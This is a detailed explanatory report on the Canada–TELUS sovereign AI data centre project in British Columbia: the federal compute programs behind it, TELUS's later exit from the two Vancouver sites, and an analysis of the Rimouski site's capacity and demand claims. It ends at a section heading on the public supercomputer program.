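# The Canada–TELUS Sovereign AI Data Centre Project in British Columbia

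## The project in outline and the terms needed to follow it

The Canada–TELUS sovereign AI data centre project is a plan to build computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) in British Columbia. On 11 May 2026 the telecom company TELUS and Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, announced that they were advancing work on three sites. TELUS would expand its existing data centre in the inland city of Kamloops. With the property developer Westbank, it would add two more in Vancouver, one in a converted office building in the Mount Pleasant neighbourhood and one in a new building downtown. In mid-November TELUS left both Vancouver sites. The Kamloops expansion continues, and Westbank intends to carry on in Vancouver with a new partner it has not publicly named.

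About five-sixths of the planned capacity was in Vancouver, the part of the project that TELUS left. *Ottawa will back Telus's AI data-centre expansion in B.C* (Hemmadi, 2026) listed up to 25 megawatts (MW, the unit of power used to state a data centre's size) for Kamloops and, for the two Vancouver sites, 26 MW at Mount Pleasant and up to 100 MW downtown. TELUS now expects Kamloops to reach 20 MW by the end of 2028, according to Daily Hive's *Telus no longer a partner*, which first reported the exit. The May figure for Kamloops was a maximum, so the lower number does not by itself mean that TELUS has cut its plans there.

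"Sovereign" refers to the aim of keeping this capacity in Canada and under Canadian control. People disagree about how much control the word requires.

### Inside an AI data centre

A data centre is a building full of computers that people use from elsewhere over a network. In an AI data centre, chips called graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the work. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which requires many small calculations at the same time. AI models require similar work, because a model is a very large collection of numbers that a computer must multiply and add billions of times to produce a useful answer. A GPU can do thousands of these calculations at once, far more than an ordinary processor. People in the field call the capacity to do these calculations "compute".

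Technicians mount several GPUs in a server, together with ordinary processors and memory, and stack the servers in tall cabinets called racks. Fast cables and switches connect the racks, because the largest models are too big for any single chip. The American company Nvidia was to supply the equipment at each of these levels in British Columbia. In its announcement, TELUS (2026) listed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin platforms for computing, and its InfiniBand and Spectrum-X Ethernet products for connecting the machines.

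The rest of the building supplies the computers with electricity and removes their heat. Transformers lower the voltage of the grid supply, and batteries and generators usually provide backup power if it fails. Nearly all the power the chips draw turns into heat, which the cooling system must remove as fast as the chips produce it. Liquid does this better than air, and TELUS chose liquid cooling for the Vancouver sites. It also planned to pipe the captured heat to other buildings to warm them.

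Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* cites the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, on how data centres use electricity. Servers use about 60 per cent, and storage and network equipment about 5 per cent each. Temperature and humidity control uses 7 to 30 per cent, depending on how efficient the site is. The difference matters to a builder with a fixed power supply, who can use any power saved on cooling to run more chips.

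### Training a model and running it

Compute serves two purposes. The first is training, which sets the numbers inside a model. The computers run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. When thousands of GPUs share the job, they must keep exchanging their results, so a slow connection holds up the whole group. A large training run can occupy one site for weeks or months, and whether that site is near a city matters little to the developer.

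Running a finished model, called inference, puts a different kind of load on computers than training does. The numbers inside the model stay fixed, and the computers use them to respond to each request. One request takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for training, but requests keep coming for as long as people use the model, and someone is usually waiting for the reply. The newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in* quotes the agency's finding that the balance of AI's energy use "has already shifted decisively from training to inference". The article also notes that data centres still tend to cluster near population centres and fibre-optic networks.

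TELUS meant its sites for both purposes. Ken Sim, Vancouver's mayor at the time of the announcement, based his case for a city location on running models. He argued in TELUS's release that the next AI applications would demand "ultra-low latency that only urban infrastructure can deliver", latency being the delay before a response arrives. But a few hundred kilometres of distance adds very little delay. Kamloops is about 350 kilometres from Vancouver by road, and a signal in optical fibre covers that distance and back in around four milliseconds, though network equipment along the way adds some more. Someone waiting for a chatbot's answer would not notice the difference, so Sim's argument holds only for applications that need much faster responses.

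### Why the size comes in megawatts

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, a unit for the rate at which a site uses electricity. Total use over time is measured in megawatt-hours. A site that drew 150 MW continuously for a year would use about 1.3 million megawatt-hours.

Builders state size this way because the available power and cooling largely determine how much computing equipment a site can operate, as Daily Hive explains. Floor area is a poor guide. The IEA calculates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027, when a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households. Two buildings with the same floor plan can therefore differ many times over in computing capacity. The number of chips is also an imperfect guide,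 because each generation of GPU does more work than the last.

The project's headline figures were more than 60,000 GPUs and more than 150 MW by 2032. That is about 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the power for other equipment. This estimate is rough because companies sometimes count all the power that enters a site and sometimes only the part that reaches the computers. Daily Hive's *Telus to build massive AI data centres at two Westbank properties* (2026) described the 150 MW as "computing capacity", while TELUS wrote of the cluster's "total capacity" without specifying further.

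In May, TELUS had secured 85 MW from the utility BC Hydro, which left at least 65 MW of the planned capacity without a power supply.

Published totals sometimes differ. Galea and Castaldo (2026), in *Telus pulls out of two planned Vancouver AI data centres* (*The Globe and Mail*), gave about 63,000 chips and up to 163 MW for the two Vancouver sites alone. In its release, TELUS gave totals for all three sites together, and Hemmadi's breakdown leaves about 126 MW for Vancouver, so the *Globe* figures may well describe the full cluster.

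### The organisations involved

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) is the federal department in charge of the AI infrastructure programs. Evan Solomon is the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. In its November 2025 budget, the government tasked him with finding promising private projects and negotiating with the companies behind them.

TELUS, a Vancouver-based company, sells phone and internet service across Canada. It opened its first AI data centre in Rimouski, Quebec, in September 2025. TELUS buys its own chips and sells access to them as a cloud service, whereas its rival Bell, as Hemmadi notes, rents its new AI data centres to specialist computing firms such as CoreWeave. Owning the chips lets a company sell a more complete service, but the company bears the loss if the chips become outdated. Darren Entwistle, the chief executive who announced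 the British Columbia plan, retired at the end of June 2026 and was succeeded by Victor Dodig, a former head of the bank CIBC.

Westbank is a Vancouver real estate developer run by its founder, Ian Gillespie. It was TELUS's partner only at the two Vancouver sites and had no announced role in Kamloops. The two companies had worked together on TELUS Garden, an earlier development in downtown Vancouver that led Westbank into the business of heating buildings from shared plants.

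BC Hydro, which the province owns, supplies most of British Columbia's electricity. The province makes data centre projects compete for power, and in February 2026 BC Hydro opened a first two-year allocation of up to 400 MW for all of them together. TELUS's 85 MW would equal about a fifth of that.

Nvidia designs the GPUs that most AI developers rely on. Its announced role in the project was as a supplier. TELUS says it was the first North American service provider to join Nvidia's official program for cloud companies.

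The Mount Pleasant conversion could not go ahead without rezoning, which Vancouver's city council decides on. The city also owns the Neighbourhood Energy Utility, a heating network that was to take waste heat from the site.

### Two federal efforts that are easy to confuse

ISED manages two separate efforts to increase Canada's "sovereign" compute, and news reports often merge them.

The AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (SCIP) is meant to fund one public supercomputer for researchers and for industrial research and development. Under ISED's *Program guide*, the program may provide up to about $890 million over seven years, and a university or non-profit organisation must lead the bid. A company like TELUS could join only as a partner in a consortium, according to a legal note on Mondaq.

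The TELUS project belongs to the other effort, "Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres" (the data centre initiative), which concerns private, commercial sites. In a call for proposals of the same name, ISED asked Canadian firms and consortia for projects with more than 100 MW of planned capacity that would serve a broad range of Canadian clients. The call offered no fixed sum. The government would sign a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a non-binding statement of intent, with the most promising applicants and then explore ways to help them build.

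Much remained open after the May announcement. The Government of Canada (2026) called the project "proposed" in its release and stated that it had not yet committed or distributed any funding. Galea and Castaldo report that TELUS and Ottawa had signed an MOU but had not settled its terms when TELUS left Vancouver. A headline about a "government-backed" data centre could easily suggest that public money was already on its way.

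The three sites together exceeded the 100 MW threshold, but after the withdrawal, Kamloops alone falls far short at 20 or 25 MW. The threshold applied to proposals in early 2026. TELUS has told Daily Hive that it is considering further sites and partners in the province and aligning its plans with the initiative, so it may still assemble a larger project, although it has not announced one.

The programs are easy to confuse, partly because of their timing and vocabulary. The government opened SCIP to applications on 15 April (Government of Canada, *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity*, 2026), less than four weeks before Solomon appeared with TELUS. TELUS also promotes its Rimouski site as Canada's fastest supercomputer. That machine is commercial and has no connection with the public system that SCIP is to fund.

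### Main events

- **September 2025:** TELUS opens its first AI data centre, in Rimouski.
- **November 2025:** In the federal budget, the government gives Solomon a mandate to negotiate non-binding MOUs with builders of AI infrastructure.
- **15 January to 15 February 2026:** ISED accepts proposals for commercial AI data centres of more than 100 MW.
- **15 April 2026:** The government opens applications for SCIP, the separate supercomputer program. They close on 1 June.
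- **11 May 2026:** Solomon and TELUS announce that they are advancing work on the three-site project.
- **End of June 2026:** Entwistle retires from TELUS and Dodig succeeds him.
- **July 2026:** Councillor Lucy Maloney fails to win support for a motion on safeguards for the Vancouver data centres, as Dellplain (2026), in *Vancouver's AI Data Centre Divide Deepens*, later recounts. The council also puts off its decision on Mount Pleasant until after the city election, according to Daily Hive's *Telus-Westbank AI data centre decision punted until after Vancouver election*.
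- **14 November 2026:** Daily Hive reports that TELUS has left both Vancouver sites. TELUS and Westbank confirm it.
- **18 November 2026:** The newly elected council votes unanimously for another motion by Maloney. It tells staff to draft a rule that would require an independent impact assessment before any data centre rezoning or permit, as Jäger (2026), in *Vancouver city council votes unanimously to 'address the risks'*, reports.
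- **27 November 2026:** A further round of public consultation on the Mount Pleasant proposal is still to come, according to Dellplain (2026), in *Council attempts to tackle the many unknowns*.

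## How Ottawa came to seek data centre partners, 2024 to February 2026

The federal government first tried to expand Canada's compute mainly through public spending. In its April 2024 budget, under Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, it set aside $2 billion over five years. By January 2026, under Mark Carney, it was inviting companies to propose much larger commercial data centres and had allocated no money to these projects. The TELUS project is part of this later approach.

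### The $2 billion strategy

Before dividing up the $2 billion, ISED consulted researchers and companies from June to September 2024. In its consultation paper, ISED described three ways to use public money. The government could build new facilities in partnership with industry. It could fund AI developers, whose purchases would give other companies a reason to build in Canada. Or it could support compute suppliers directly, through grants, tax breaks or energy incentives.

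François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, launched the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy on 5 December 2024. It had three parts, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024). ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, breaks down the public part.

| Part | Maximum sum | Purpose |
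|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Challenge | $700 million | Help companies and their partners build or expand commercial AI data centres |
| Public supercomputing | $1 billion | Build a public supercomputer through SCIP ($705 million) and a smaller secure facility ($95 million), and expand public computing in the near term ($200 million) |
| AI Compute Access Fund | $300 million | Help smaller businesses pay for compute |

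The AI Compute Challenge was the part relevant to companies that wanted to build data centres. Chrystia Freeland, then deputy prime minister, said in the Government of Canada's *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere* (2024) that the $700 million was meant to "crowd in private capital". Public money would cover enough of a project's cost to persuade private investors to pay for the rest.

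### The evidence of a shortage

Officials justified the spending partly by comparing Canada with other countries. ISED's *What We Heard Report* (2024), a summary of the consultation, put Canada behind every other G7 country in high-performance computing. ISED's *Consultations on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Compute* cited a ranking of 61 countries in which Canada's AI infrastructure fell from 15th place in 2021 to 23rd in 2023. The same page lists earlier federal spending: $572.5 million in the 2018 budget for research computing and data of all kinds, but only $40 million in 2021 for computing dedicated to AI. The European Union had put €7 billion into a shared supercomputing program, and the United Kingdom £900 million into domestic capacity, according to the consultation paper.

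The Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, had already warned in *Can Canada Compute* (March 2024) that Canada had the talent and algorithms for AI but was short of compute. The Dais later wrote that this work had helped inform the $2 billion fund, but cautioned that the new programs were too small to meet everyone's needs.

Compute users described two different problems. Academic researchers mostly relied on a national network of public machines, which the Digital Research Alliance of Canada offers them for free, and their main complaint was that it had too little capacity. In ISED's online survey, 43 per cent of respondents from the research community named availability as a barrier, and 25 per cent named cost. They described long waits and a shortage of recent GPUs, and some participants warned that researchers might change their projects to fit the machines they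 could get.

Companies mostly rented computing power from hyperscalers, very large cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their main problem was price, which 45 per cent of Canadian AI firms and developers named as a barrier. Some also felt locked in to one provider as their bills rose. But ISED concluded that, apart from price, access was "less of an issue for industry", except for smaller companies seeking short-term contracts and companies whose data had to stay in Canada.

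These percentages are at best a rough guide, because ISED's 942 survey responses came from people who chose to take part, and the completion rate was 22 per cent. The survey also dates from mid-2024, so it does not show how much demand there was by 2026. It suggests that the early evidence was stronger for a public supercomputer and for help with bills than for large new commercial data centres. The case for those centres depended more on other aims, such as lowering prices through competition and keeping sensitive data under Canadian control.

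### The award to Cohere

Cohere, a Toronto firm founded in 2019, develops large language models for businesses. Its co-founder Nick Frosst said it did not train them in Canada because the necessary compute was not available there. It had instead used American infrastructure from providers such as Google.

Cohere was the first recipient of AI Compute Challenge funding. Freeland announced the award the day after the strategy's launch, and the government finalised it on 20 March 2025, at up to $240 million towards a $725 million project (Government of Canada, 2025). The maximum award was about a third of the project's cost and about a third of the Challenge's total funding.

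Hemmadi (2025), in *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere's $725M Canadian AI compute plan*, reported that Cohere would spend the money on processing power from a new facility of CoreWeave, a cloud computing company based in New Jersey, rather than build a data centre itself. CoreWeave builds and operates the site in Cambridge, Ontario, according to ISED's *Strategic Response Fund* statement on the project. Cohere is the anchor tenant, the large customer whose early commitment makes a building worth financing, but other companies can also rent capacity there. In the terms of the consultation paper, Ottawa was funding an AI developer so that its demand would bring a data centre to Canada.

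Canadian data centre operators objected that a program meant to strengthen the domestic industry was helping to finance an American competitor. Michael Cooper, a Conservative MP, later raised the point with Solomon at the House of Commons ethics committee. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Cooper called the award a handout to a US company and asked why the government had not required a Canadian builder and operator. He gave the example of eStruxture, which he said had built and operated 14 data centres.

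Solomon replied that the investment was in Cohere, a Canadian company with Canadian jobs and intellectual property, and that the government should not tell chief executives how to run their businesses. A senior official had defended the deal more fully to Hemmadi in March 2025, saying that Cohere had chosen the operator. Frosst said that Cohere had picked CoreWeave through a competitive process. The official added that no other Canadian AI firm was large enough to justify a new facility by itself, so the deal was a chance to attract foreign investment, and that it was likely to be a "one-off" in size and structure.

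Cooper asked several times whether the government had known that the money would go to CoreWeave, and Solomon did not answer directly. The government knew by the time it finalised the award, since the official discussed CoreWeave's role with Hemmadi that same day. Ottawa had negotiated the project's scope and obtained assurances that the facility would open in 2025, so Cooper's claim that there were "no strings attached" goes too far. Cohere also received compute for the money.

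Whether the award was good depends on the strategy's purpose. The award helped a Canadian developer and brought more computing capacity to Canada, but it did little for Canadian ownership of that capacity, and an American operator may be subject to US legal demands. A Canadian operator would have kept only part of the money in the country, since most of the cost of an AI data centre is computing equipment. The Logic reports that Canadian hardware firms feared the strategy would mostly benefit US chipmakers. CoreWeave was filling its site with Nvidia chips, and TELUS also buys from Nvidia.

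The official told Hemmadi that the program would in future probably back Canadian suppliers of compute rather than buyers. TELUS would fit that description.

### What Budget 2025 changed

By the federal budget of 4 November 2025, companies were proposing far more projects to the government than it was willing to finance. At a conference the day before, Solomon spoke of "dozens and dozens of data-centre term sheets", or outlines of proposed deals. Many companies wanted a federal backstop, a guarantee that the government would cover a payment or purchase if someone else failed to make it. *Budget reveals how Ottawa plans to make data-centre deals* (Hemmadi, 2025) describes the government's response.

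It gave Solomon the mandate to negotiate MOUs, but no new capital for them. It also did not revive a much larger plan from the Trudeau government, which in December 2024 had committed $15 billion in loans and equity to data centres that Canadian pension funds would also back. The government had hoped to generate $45 billion in projects, but the program never opened.

In the second change, the government planned to let the Canada Infrastructure Bank invest in AI infrastructure. The bank is a federal corporation that lends to and invests in infrastructure alongside private investors. The law firm Dentons explains that the budget plan would raise the bank's capital from $35 billion to $45 billion and allow it to invest in any "nation-building" project that the federal Major Projects Office referred to it, whatever the sector. The $45 billion is for all of the bank's work, not just data centres.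 Because the bank makes loans and investments, a company would generally have to repay the money or give up a share of its returns.

The budget included $925.6 million over five years for public AI computing infrastructure. This money was not for commercial sites like those TELUS planned, and the government had already provided for $800 million of it. The Dais calculated that almost 90 per cent of the budget's direct AI funding was not new.

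Solomon was cautious partly because he feared the AI boom might not last. If it paused, he argued, the government would need to be as cautious as any other investor. Some in the industry did not want direct funding either. Simon Ahdoot, chief executive of the Montreal computing company Hypertec, argued that there was plenty of private money for AI and that Ottawa could help most by lowering borrowing costs. John Watson of Bell wanted governments to commit to buying compute from Canadian-owned providers and to give tax incentives to companies that did the same.

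A senior official told Hemmadi that federal support could take the form of an offtake agreement or a revenue guarantee. In an offtake agreement, the government commits to buying a set amount of a data centre's compute. Lenders worry that a new facility will not find enough customers to repay its debt, so a reliable buyer makes them more willing to lend, and at a lower interest rate. The government gets computing power for its money, but it may pay more than the market rate if prices fall. A revenue guarantee promises the builder a minimum income. It costs the government nothing while the builder earns at least that minimum, but in a slump many data centres could need payments at once, which is the risk Solomon was worried about.

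Solomon said that the government's most sensitive data would "require some data centres", but that he was not there "to necessarily support a huge industry". The government also could not move its existing computing quickly. ISED had estimated that it would need up to three years to switch its own computing away from Amazon Web Services, and that other hyperscalers were the only likely alternative.

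### The call for proposals

ISED gave applicants one month, from 15 January 2026, to propose projects of more than 100 MW. This threshold excluded all but very large projects, since a standard data centre usually needs 5 to 10 MW, according to the IEA figures cited in BetaKit's *Feds call for proposals to build large-scale data centres in Canada*. The law firm Torys' *Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large‑scale AI data centres* (2026) cites estimates by the investment company Brookfield that each megawatt costs about $10 million for construction and more than $30 million for computing equipment. At those rates, a 100 MW project would cost over $4 billion, nearly six times the entire budget of the AI Compute Challenge.

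A project could have more than one location. ISED asked on the intake form for the project's "location(s)", or the address of its largest part. This mattered for TELUS because even its largest site, at up to 100 MW, would not have passed the threshold by itself.

The form began with seven yes-or-no questions:

- Will a Canadian-controlled organisation have majority control of the project?
- Will all the data it processes stay in Canada?
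- Are electricity supply agreements in place or under negotiation?
- Are water supply agreements in place or under negotiation?
- Does the site have its zoning and permits, or is that process under way?
- Has the applicant identified Canadian vendors for parts of the technology?
- Has it identified tenants?

Applicants could explain a "no", so it did not rule a project out. Canadian control therefore counted in a project's favour but was not required, at least on the form. Several questions were also easy to answer "yes" to. A developer could do so on zoning after only starting the process, and on electricity while still negotiating for it. The answers could not show whether a city council would approve the building or how much of the necessary power the developer would get.

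Applicants then had to describe the project in more detail, including its timeline, its capital cost, the number and type of GPUs, and whether the company would own them or have tenants bring their own. ISED asked who would control the facility and have access to its data. Applicants also had to explain where the electricity would come from and how they would limit effects such as noise and water use. They could report how much waste energy the site would reuse, and here TELUS could point to its plan to heat other buildings. ISED asked about consultation with Indigenous communities but had no specific question about consulting other people living near the site.

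ISED listed seven criteria for judging the proposals: economic benefit, Indigenous participation, sovereignty, energy, performance, readiness, and cost and structure. It did not say how much weight each would carry, but it said it preferred, among other things, projects with a clear path to completion, a small environmental impact, and Canadian partners and suppliers. ISED also told applicants it would use AI to help summarise their submissions.

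ISED preferred projects that were likely to be completed, but it also asked applicants to justify their need for federal support and explain what they would do without it. These demands were hard to reconcile, because a company with secure financing might not need federal support, while one that depended on it would be less certain to complete its project. The best candidate probably had a site and customers but also a financing gap that a federal commitment could close.

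### What an MOU could promise

Successful applicants might be offered an MOU. ISED described it on the form as "potential" and "non-binding", and an ISED spokesperson told BetaKit that the MOUs were not contracts. Such an MOU could record what the company hoped to build and which forms of federal help the two sides would discuss. It might also help the company with lenders and customers, as a sign that Ottawa took the project seriously.

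An MOU could not oblige the government to lend money, buy compute or guarantee anyone's revenue. Any of those would need a separate, binding agreement. The company would remain free to shrink or drop its project, and under the terms of the form it bore all its own costs in the meantime. An MOU also gave no rights to things outside federal control, such as electricity from BC Hydro or rezoning in Vancouver.

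Torys advised potential investors that there was little detail on how an MOU would lead to support. The spokesperson told BetaKit that no funding had been allocated and that the $2 billion from the 2024 budget would not go to these projects. However, ISED could refer proposals outside the initiative's scope to the AI Compute Challenge, which is part of the $2 billion, or to the Canada Infrastructure Bank and other federal agencies.

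Even so, ISED received more than 160 proposals, according to its June 2026 briefing note. If all of them met the threshold, they totalled more than 16,000 MW, over 40 times BC Hydro's first two-year allocation for data centres. Many were probably speculative, since submitting an intake form takes little effort compared with building a data centre. The government had said it would select only a limited number, so most would not be selected.

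ISED's note of 8 June does not break down the proposals by size, province or ownership. On 23 April, a senator had asked how many of them were Canadian-controlled "end to end" (Senate of Canada, *Artificial Intelligence and Data*, 2026). According to the note, the evaluation was still in progress. Solomon had appeared with TELUS four weeks before the note, so the government seems to have gone ahead with its first project before it had finished assessing the others.

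## TELUS's first AI data centre in Rimouski, from September 2025

TELUS based its case for the British Columbia plan on its site in Rimouski, Quebec, where it said customers had taken all the capacity by May 2026. The Rimouski machine probably had about 500 GPUs, while the British Columbia plan called for more than 60,000, roughly 120 times as many. Full use of the Rimouski site is therefore weak evidence that customers would fill the larger one.

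### The site and its suppliers

Rimouski is a small city on the south shore of the St. Lawrence River, northeast of Quebec City. TELUS already had a data centre there, and in March 2025 it announced that it would upgrade the site for AI with Nvidia's help, according to BetaKit's *Telus opens inaugural Sovereign AI Factory in Rimouski*. TELUS announced the opening of the site, which it called its Sovereign AI Factory, on 24 September 2025 during an AI conference in Montreal, where Solomon joined two TELUS executives on stage. In its opening release, carried in TelecomTV's *Telus opens Canada’s first fully sovereign AI factory*, TELUS said the site was already serving customers.

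The GPUs are Nvidia H200s, one generation older than the Grace Blackwell chips listed for British Columbia. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American server maker, designed the system. Nvidia also supplied the InfiniBand network that connects the servers, and Intel supplied the CPUs. TELUS provides the building and fibre connection and operates the site.

TELUS is an official Nvidia Cloud Partner. TELUS (2026) called itself the first North American "service provider" with this status, probably meaning the first telecom company, since American computing firms such as CoreWeave were already selling cloud services based on Nvidia chips. The status shows that TELUS can obtain and run Nvidia's equipment, but it does not guarantee customers.

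TELUS says that 99 per cent of the site's energy is renewable. This is largely because Quebec generates almost all its electricity from hydro. According to iPhone in Canada's *Telus Opens First Sovereign AI Factory in Quebec* (2025), the site also uses natural cooling, which replaces much of the refrigeration with cold outdoor conditions, and TELUS says that this cuts water use by 75 per cent.

The same article described the site as three times as efficient as the industry average. An earlier TELUS release, *AI that works for everyone*, applied that figure only to "excess power usage", the electricity used for cooling and other overheads rather than computing. If an average site uses 50 kilowatts of overhead for every 100 kilowatts of computing, a site three times as efficient by this measure would use about 17. Its total consumption would be 117 kilowatts instead of 150, a saving of 22 per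 cent rather than the two-thirds that the article's wording might suggest.

### How the TOP500 list ranks it

In November 2025 the Rimouski machine entered the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. To get a place, operators time their machines on a standard problem called High-Performance Linpack. The machine must solve millions of equations with as many unknowns, and every unknown can appear in every equation.

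Solving *n* of these equations takes about ⅔*n*³ arithmetic operations. Dividing that number by the time taken gives the score in operations per second, or "flops". The operator chooses *n* and usually makes it nearly as large as the machine's memory allows, because the chips then spend more of their time calculating rather than exchanging data.

TOP500 lists the Rimouski run with an *n* of 2,853,888 and a score of 22.74 petaflops (22.74 quadrillion operations per second), which is 83 per cent of the machine's theoretical maximum. The calculation needed about 15.5 quintillion operations, so it must have taken a little over 11 minutes.

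This put Rimouski 78th in the world, and TELUS (2025) announced it as Canada's fastest and most powerful supercomputer. That claim covers only machines whose owners chose to run the test and submit the result. By June 2026 Rimouski had fallen to 95th with the same score because faster machines had joined the list (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026). Fir, a public research machine at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, was 105th with 19.96 petaflops. The next list came out on 16 November 2026 and had only 27 new systems (TOP500, 2026), so newcomers alone could have pushed Rimouski no lower than 122nd.

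### How large the machine is

TELUS named the type of GPU in its November 2025 release but gave no GPU count, power draw or cost. We can estimate the count from the TOP500 entry, which lists 70,560 "cores". This total includes both the cores of the ordinary processors and the computing blocks inside the GPUs. An H200 has 132 of these blocks. A server of the model in Rimouski holds eight H200s and two 32-core Intel processors, for a total of 1,120 cores. Dividing 70,560 by 1,120 gives exactly 63 servers, or 504 GPUs.

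The size of the test problem supports this estimate. Linpack had to store about 8.1 trillion numbers at eight bytes each, or 65 terabytes. That would fill 92 per cent of the memory of 504 H200s, about what an operator aiming for a high score would choose. The estimate covers only the machine TELUS tested. The site may have more GPUs today, because TELUS may have left some out of the test or added more later.

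The entry doesn't list power use, but it can be estimated from similar machines. The June 2026 list (TOP500, 2026) gives both score and power for H200 systems at New York University (10.79 petaflops, 211 kilowatts), the University of Utah (12.85 petaflops, 307 kilowatts) and Harvard (19.45 petaflops, 384 kilowatts). If Rimouski used as much power per petaflop as these three, its computers drew between 445 and 545 kilowatts during the test. With cooling and other overheads, the total would be around 0.6 megawatts, far less than even a standard data centre needs.

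The cost is harder to estimate. Brookfield's figure of more than $30 million per megawatt for computing equipment would imply at least $15 million to $20 million for Rimouski. But that figure is for new, very large projects, and a buyer of 63 servers may pay different prices.

### Why the score says little about AI work

Linpack requires high precision, with 64 binary digits for each number. Scientists need this for work such as climate modelling, where small errors can build up. AI models work with much less precision, and developers usually train and run them with 16 digits or fewer because this lets chips do many more operations per second. A chip designer can therefore make a GPU much better for AI without improving its Linpack score.

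HiPerGator AI, at the University of Florida, also has 504 Nvidia GPUs when the number is calculated from its core count in the same way, but they are B200s, the generation after the H200. A B200 does low-precision arithmetic more than twice as fast as an H200. Yet HiPerGator AI scored 17.49 petaflops, 23 per cent less than Rimouski, and ranked 125th in June 2026, 30 places lower. An AI developer would probably still prefer HiPerGator AI for its faster low-precision arithmetic.

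Another benchmark, HPL-MxP, lets a computer do much of the work at lower precision. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, took first place on the main TOP500 list in June 2026 (TOP500, 2026). But the top three machines on HPL-MxP were all built by HPE, according to HPE (2026), so LineShine, which is not an HPE machine, came fourth at best.

Even a good AI benchmark would leave out much of what matters to a customer. In a Linpack run, all the chips work on one problem for a few minutes. A commercial site runs jobs of different sizes for many customers, who also care about price, reliability, software and how long they wait for a free GPU.

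### Who uses it

The companies named at the opening were OpenText, Accenture and League. Pounds's *Canada Goes All In on AI*, written for Nvidia, identified OpenText, a Canadian business software company, as an existing client. League, which makes software that people use to manage their health care, was going to run its AI products in Rimouski. The consulting firm Accenture planned to develop industry-specific AI tools there for its Canadian clients.

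In October 2025, another consulting firm, EY Canada, installed FlexiGenAI, its platform for AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks). TELUS and EY Canada's *EY Canada deploys its FlexiGenAI platform on TELUS' Sovereign AI Factory* (2025) presents the platform as a service for government agencies and Canadian businesses. EY and Accenture are therefore partly intermediaries, and their need for computing power depends on how many of their own clients want these tools.

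In February 2026, TELUS invited startups, small businesses, university labs and research teams to use the site but did not publish a price, according to iPhone in Canada's *Telus opens Canada’s fastest AI supercomputer to startups and small business* (2026). So TELUS was still looking for users more than four months after the site opened.

TELUS may be a significant customer of its own site. In November 2025 it listed better customer service and improved telecom networks among the intended uses, and TELUS needs both for its own business. Using its own GPUs for this work would make sense, but it would not show that other organisations will pay for more.

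### What "sold out" could mean

In May 2026, less than eight months after the opening, Entwistle said that "unprecedented demand" had "completely sold out" the site. The Government of Canada's release included his statement as a quotation from TELUS, so it is not independent confirmation. An executive at Nvidia, which sells TELUS the chips, said in TELUS's release that AI companies were already training and running models on the platform.

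TELUS did not say how many GPUs customers had reserved, for how long, at what price, or how many it was using itself. The length of the contracts matters most to anyone deciding whether to finance a larger site. Three-year contracts for every GPU would give TELUS income it could count on for much of the chips' useful life, while three-month contracts could leave the site half empty by autumn. It is quite plausible that at least some of the capacity was on short contracts, since TELUS was recruiting startups in February and smaller companies had told ISED in 2024 that they had trouble finding short-term access.

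The price of access matters too, because almost any site will fill up if it is cheap enough. A company opening its first AI data centre has good reason to offer discounts, since early customers help it attract others. Demand at discounted prices would not show that customers would pay enough to cover the cost of a much larger project.

The table compares Rimouski with the British Columbia plan. It also shows the remaining site, in Kamloops, because TELUS has since pulled out of its two Vancouver data centres (Nichols, 2026, *Telus pulls out of two government-backed AI data centres in Vancouver*). The GPU count for Kamloops is an estimate based on the full plan's average of 2.5 kilowatts per GPU.

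| Site | GPUs | Power | GPUs compared with Rimouski | Power compared with Rimouski |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rimouski, as tested in 2025 | about 504 (estimate) | about 0.6 MW (estimate) | 1 | 1 |
| Kamloops, expected by the end of 2028 | about 8,000 (estimate) | 20 MW | 16 times | 33 times |
| Full British Columbia plan, by 2032 | more than 60,000 | more than 150 MW | 119 times | 250 times |

Even if TELUS had doubled its GPUs in Rimouski since the test, the full plan would still have been about 60 times larger. The GPU count also understates the difference, because each of the newer chips can do several times as much AI work as an H200.

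At an illustrative price of $4 an hour for each GPU, renting out Rimouski's 504 GPUs around the clock would bring in about $18 million a year. For 60,000 GPUs in British Columbia, customers would have to spend $2.1 billion a year. One mid-sized AI company could fill Rimouski, and Cohere's $725 million computing project was far larger than the whole site. Filling the British Columbia sites would have required many more customers or a few very large ones.

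TELUS showed in Rimouski that it could install and run a modern GPU system and find organisations that wanted to use it. Some of them may have chosen it because the data stays in Canada, which suggests at least a small market for such a service. But the customers who care most about keeping data in Canada are also likely to sign up first, so TELUS could not assume that later ones would be as easy to find.

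TELUS also planned to build in stages, an approach Entwistle called "modular" and "demand-driven", with a target of 60,000 GPUs by 2032. The company could add chips as customers signed contracts and stop if they did not. The fact that Rimouski was full was a reasonable argument for adding perhaps a few thousand GPUs next. To reach 60,000 by 2032, though, TELUS would have had to more than double the number of GPUs in use every year for six years. Long-term contracts with large customers would have been much better evidence for growth on that scale, but TELUS announced none in its May release.

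## The public supercomputer program opened in April 2026

In ISED's 2024 consultation, researchers who used Canada's public machines complained of long waits and too few recent GPUs. Through the AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (SCIP), the government plans to address these complaints by paying a university or non-profit organisation to build and run one large AI supercomputer. ISED took applications from 15 April to 1 June 2026 but had not named a winner by early December.

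### What $890 million could buy

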